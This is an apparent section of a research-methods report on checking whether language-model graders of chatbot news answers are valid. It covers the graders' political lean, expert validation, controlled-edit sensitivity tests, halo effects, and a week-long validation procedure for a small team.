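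The graders agreed about direction, but this may be because they share a political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 models how they would vote in US Supreme Court cases, and all of them were to the left of the court's moderate conservatives. Voting on a legal case is different from grading an article, but a panel can't cancel out a lean that all its members share. The encyclopedia study also took its definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy. This probably didn't determine the result, since 86% of the ratings in a sample stayed the same when the definition was removed. The study had no human ratings for comparison.

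*PoliticsBench* (2026) gives a possible example of graders sharing a political lean. Three graders, chosen to span the political range, scored three trial answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The left-wing answer averaged 50, the right-wing answer −62 and the balanced one 15.5. The graders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, but their agreement doesn't show whether they were all off-centre or the "balanced" answer really leaned left, and one answer of each kind is too few to tell.

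Comparisons with human graders don't yet settle whether language models are reliable graders. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average scores of three model graders and three people had a correlation of 0.63 on 100 answers, but the correlation would be the same if the models placed every answer one point too far left. *Poli-Bias* used more direct checks. Hiding the countries' names barely changed the scores, and a grader from another company ranked the tested models in the same order.

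The choice of grader affects how many answers are judged neutral, but there is little evidence that politics is the reason. A single grader's rankings of chatbots are safer to rely on than its pass rates. Anyone who needs the pass rate should compare the grader's judgments with those of people from each political side.

### Forum AI's validation study

Forum AI's *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* is the most thorough attempt to check model graders against human judgement on news. It tests whether experts agree with one another when they apply written standards, and then whether a model grader agrees with the experts.

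Two experts who hadn't written the standards labelled the same items separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Forum AI adjusted the model grader on one batch of items and tested it on another, without changing the standards. The grader uses a language model only for steps that need judgement. Ordinary code does the rest, such as combining the labels for an answer's sources into a score from 0 to 100. These are the results on the test items.

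| Standard | Experts' agreement (alpha, with 95% interval) | Grader against experts' consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, in six categories | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 |
| Which way a slanted answer leans | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 |

Forum AI had set a minimum alpha of 0.67. Political lean fell just short, and the intervals for state control and neutrality reach well below 0.67. Wide intervals are expected for those two standards because each had only about 150 test items.

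The two columns use different measures, so the grader's 0.86 for neutrality can't be compared directly with the experts' 0.72. The grader matched the consensus on 86% of 159 answers, of which about 99 seem to have failed. That gives a kappa of about 0.70, so the grader agreed with the consensus roughly as well as the experts agreed with each other. The F1 figures give common categories more weight. With equal weights, source type drops to 0.75 and political lean to 0.73.

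Forum AI then tested whether a capable model could build a grader for source quality without the experts' help. It gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, a short description of the task and had each build its own grader.

| Agreement with the experts | With expert standards | Codex alone | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
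| Ranking whole answers by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average error on whole answers, in points out of 100 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

Forum AI's grader led by a wide margin, but the comparison was uneven. The other graders had one round of refinement and no expert labels, while Forum AI's went through repeated rounds against labelled examples. Some of its lead may come from the examples rather than the experts' reasoning. The experts' categories also defined what counted as a bad source, so a grader using a different but sensible definition would have scored poorly.

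The 0.37 matters more than the 0.79 because users read whole answers, and on those even the expert-guided grader agreed only loosely with the experts. Its scores might still rank chatbots correctly when averaged over hundreds of answers, but its score for a single answer isn't very reliable.

Forum AI also sells evaluations of this kind, so it benefits if expert-guided graders look good. The paper argues against companies grading themselves, and the same argument implies that somebody else should repeat this study. The paper acknowledges that a different panel of experts might set different standards.

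The study covers only sources and neutrality. Forum AI hadn't finished validating its grader for factual accuracy, so the study is not evidence for the company's finding that nearly 36% of chatbots' election answers contained a factual error.

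## Testing whether each score responds to the right change

Graders can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip and one of them had the wrong destination. A model grader had counted every statement that conflicted with the facts as an error. The error rate rose from 29% to 55% when the agents could read each other's messages, but the other agents were mostly pointing out the mistake, in sentences such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

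Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the saved messages. When the labels counted any mention of a wrong fact, they agreed well with the first grader's (a kappa of 0.71) and showed a similar increase. When they counted only wrong facts that the agents themselves asserted, the increase disappeared. No human has checked these labels yet.

In the traffic example, the first grader's rule would penalize answer G for repeating the campaigner's false claim, even though G repeats it to correct it. Even if every grader agreed that G contains a false statement, a chatbot could still raise its factuality score by leaving the correction out.

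A valid grader has to change its verdict when the relevant quality changes and keep it when something else does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven model graders on both, using the task of judging whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as reordering a sentence, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim overreach. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time. Most of the graders were small or cheap models, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of the overreaching edits. A program that passed everything would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so a high score on the first measure alone is little evidence that a grader is valid.

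### The controlled-edit test

The same idea works for all three dimensions:

1. Choose answers that pass every criterion, such as "In August, traffic was down 4%. Traders report lost sales, and residents report cleaner air."
2. Copy each answer and make one edit. One copy says 14% instead of 4%, another leaves out the residents, and a third says "Traffic is down 12%", which was the March figure.
3. Grade the original and each copy separately, without telling the grader which is which.
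4. Record which scores fell.

For edit $j$ and dimension $k$, the result is

$$m_{jk} = \frac{\text{answers whose score on } k \text{ fell after edit } j}{\text{answers that received edit } j}.$$

The figures in this table are invented, for a test with 50 answers.

| Edit | Factuality fell | Impartiality fell | Recency fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a number | 92% | 8% | 44% |
| Remove one side's view | 6% | 58% | 4% |
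| Replace a current fact with its predecessor | 30% | 6% | 88% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how sensitive each score is to the fault it should detect. The factuality and recency scores did well, but the impartiality score missed 21 of the 50 one-sided answers. The other cells show leakage, where a fault on one dimension lowers the score on another.

The largest leak is the 44%. The question "Is the main figure the latest one available?" could cause it, because 14% is an invented figure and so can't be the latest one. Asking "Does the answer give a figure that a newer one has replaced?" instead would keep invented figures from affecting the recency score.

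Replacing a current fact with an outdated one should lower the factuality score nearly every time under the answer-day convention and almost never under the own-date convention. If the score drops in 30% of cases, that is wrong under both and suggests that the instructions don't say which convention to use.

### The EURECOM study

In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues at EURECOM, a French engineering school, used corrupted answers to compare methods of scoring factuality. They took 100 questions and reference answers from a set of real Google searches. A program paraphrased each reference answer and then wrote four versions with more and more errors, making 500 answers in all. For an answer about American independence, the first corrupted version moves the declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The next also changes the year to 1781, and the last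 says the colonies escaped Spanish rule.

A good method's scores should fall steadily as the errors increase, giving a correlation near −1.

| Method | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, each asked directly for a score | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, which splits answers into claims and compares them with the reference | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| A cheaper version of RAGAS, with open models | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

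Checking claims worked better than asking a model directly for a score. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts the program had left intact in the worst version. Model size mattered little among the direct graders. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) had the same linear correlation as Phi-4 (14 billion).

However, the design favors claim counting. The example question asks whom the United States won its independence from, and the first three corrupted versions still answer Britain. A grader that scored mainly on the direct answer would give those three similar scores and the fourth a much lower one. That is a defensible way to grade, but it would look like poor sensitivity in this test.

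Gharsallah and colleagues also asked two people to compare the program's edits with a human expert's on 20 questions. These reviewers mostly found both sets of edits equally good, and the researchers suggest using about 50 examples for a firmer result. The study measured only factuality, so it can't show whether a wrong date would also have lowered an impartiality score.

### Halo effects in people and models

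Psychologists have known since at least 1920 that a rater's overall impression of someone can affect ratings of separate qualities. In grading, this halo effect means that one noticeable fault lowers scores for unrelated qualities.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) checked that crowd workers were paying attention by including some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these answers as off-topic. They also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

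Model graders can do the same. Hu, Gao and colleagues ran a much larger version of the controlled-edit test in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), using 18 kinds of edit and 11 criteria. This part of their results shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Edit | Consistency with the source | Grammar | Fluency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
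| Insert a conflicting fact | 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.52 |
| Add spelling mistakes | 1.22 | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

A false fact lowered an answer's grammar score by nearly three points. Deleting a sentence barely lowered any score, even informativeness, so a grader may also fail to notice a missing viewpoint. GPT-4 was better than the other model at catching the intended faults, but its scores on unrelated criteria also changed more. Telling the grader to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Both models are old, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current graders.

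It isn't clear that models show more halo than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared model graders with trained human raters on school essays. It measured halo by how closely an essay's sub-scores still moved together after allowing for the essay's quality and the rater's strictness. On one set of essays, the median for models was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for models and people, had pointed the other way, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

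The study's remedy is to grade each dimension in a separate prompt, which cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheap models. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also credits separate scoring with reducing the problem. Grading three dimensions this way triples the number of calls, but that seems worthwhile to get scores that measure different things.

### Changes that should make no difference

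A paraphrase shouldn't change any score, but it often does. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the result of the gender swap is little evidence of gender bias. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical prompts against paraphrases that changed a similar share of the words, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a clear effect. Some effects do remain after this kind of comparison, including a gender bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

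The controlled-edit test should include the same comparison. If a paraphrase lowers recency scores 4% of the time, the 44% leak in the invented table is a real effect, while the 4% figure next to it is noise.

**Party names.** Suppose an answer says that one party supports the traffic scheme and another opposes it. Swapping the names shouldn't change its impartiality score. But if the parties are real, the swap makes the answer false, so its factuality score should fall. The tester can avoid this by using invented party names or by changing the evidence to match the swap. As with mirrored questions, the tester should also record which side each score change favours, to tell a biased grader from an unstable one.

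Without a swap, the cause of a gap in ratings is hard to identify. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowd workers overrated the truth of statements associated with the Australian Labor Party more than those associated with the rival Liberal Party. But the two parties' statements were different, so either the content or the party name could explain the gap.

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by having models answer some prompts cautiously and others with authority. Crowd workers found factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers and 2.2% of the authoritative ones. When the researchers checked about 50 answers in each style themselves, they found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the authoritative ones. The authoritative tone therefore made answers look more accurate to crowd workers, even though those answers contained errors more often.

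**Length.** Padding is hard to test because filler can add claims. Chen and colleagues used a program to lengthen sentences, and it added phrases such as "as is well known", which the evidence didn't support. In about two-thirds of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the padding had changed the strength of the claim. Filtering out such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so much about harmless padding that the researchers dropped it. A safer way to pad a chatbot's answer may be to repeat something it already says.

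**Author labels.** In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), graders gave matched content about 4.9 points when a label credited it to themselves and 4.5 when the label credited another model. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that the effect varies by grader and text: Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher under a rival's label, while Gemini marked a different text down by 0.28. Because the effect varies, removing the labels is easier than correcting for them.

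### Real correlation or leakage

Scores for different dimensions often rise and fall together. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the correlations between five criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts. This could be a halo effect, but the answers themselves could also be strong or weak on several criteria at once. For example, a chatbot that fails to find the council's August report may both give the older March traffic figure and leave out the residents' comments in that report.

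Suppose that of 100 answers, 20 are both outdated and one-sided, 10 are only outdated, 10 are only one-sided and 60 are neither. A perfect grader's pass-or-fail verdicts on recency and impartiality would have a correlation of 0.52 without any leakage. A correlation between the two scores on ordinary answers therefore can't show whether there is leakage.

Editing an answer can show whether one fault affects both scores, because an edit changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an answer uses a March figure when an August one is available, and also leaves out the residents' views. If the tester replaces only the figure, the recency score should rise and the impartiality score should stay low, because the residents' views are still missing. If the impartiality score rises too, the old figure was lowering it. If it stays the same across many such edits, the correlation between the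 two scores was probably real, meaning that outdated answers also tended to be one-sided.

A third possibility is that two criteria partly measure the same thing. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit medical answers so that each failed one criterion from an expert rubric. In 53% of cases, at least one other criterion failed as well. When the model edited answers to pass a criterion they had failed, another began to pass in 29% of cases. Some of this may come from edits that changed more than they should have. But if two people agree that an edit changed only what it should have and that the answer now deserves to fail both criteria, the criteria overlap, and merging them would stop the rubric from counting one fault twice.

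The study also gives a reason to test repairs as well as damage, since a score that detects damage may still be poor at recognizing improvement. Answers changed to fail every criterion in a machine-written rubric also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed before, but answers changed to pass every machine-written criterion passed at most 11% of the expert criteria they had failed before.

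### A validation procedure for a small team

Three people and a model grader could run the following test in about a week.

1. **Write down the expected result of each edit.** This includes whether an outdated fact should lower factuality.
2. **Collect 60 answers, each to a different question, that pass everything.** The answers need to include contested subjects and facts that change. About 50 should survive the checks in step 4.
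3. **Make six copies of each.** Three contain the faults in the table above. The other three contain a paraphrase, a change of tone and some harmless repetition. Where an answer mentions parties, add a copy with the names swapped.
4. **Have two people check every pair without knowing which version is the original.** They say which dimensions differ, and the team drops any edit on which they disagree or that changed the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues lost 42 of 288 intended faults this way. At two minutes a pair, 360 pairs take each person 12 hours.
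5. **Grade the surviving versions in random order.** Each answer gets a separate prompt for each dimension, which makes about 1,050 verdicts.
6. **Fill in the table and subtract the paraphrase result from each cell.**
7. **Repair 20 real answers that have two faults, one fault at a time.** Check that only the matching score rises.

With 50 answers per cell, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If none of the 50 scores in a cell drops, the true rate of drops could still be as high as 6%. This sample is large enough to identify a bad criterion but too small to choose between two good ones.

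The team should investigate a criterion if its score falls for fewer than 80% of the answers with the fault it is meant to detect, or if a different fault lowers the score at least 10 percentage points more often than a paraphrase does. These limits are judgement calls, and a test of medical answers might need stricter ones. Ten percentage points is only five answers, so somebody should read those five before changing anything.

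To find out whether the criterion's wording or the model caused the failures, the third person, who hasn't seen the edits, grades 20 of the failed cases using the same criterion. If that person makes the same mistakes as the model, the criterion needs rewriting. If not, the team can try other phrasings or another model. This step uses both correct labels and varied phrasings, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* notes that questions about the grader itself require one or the other.

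A new version of the grader needs to be tested, even if the rubric hasn't changed. One model update in Sunkavalli's study lowered essay scores by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

The impartiality criterion in the invented table needs more work because it detected only 58% of one-sided answers. If the third person also passes answers that omit the residents, the team could replace "Is the answer balanced?" with "Does the answer report every viewpoint on the list?" and repeat the test on new answers.
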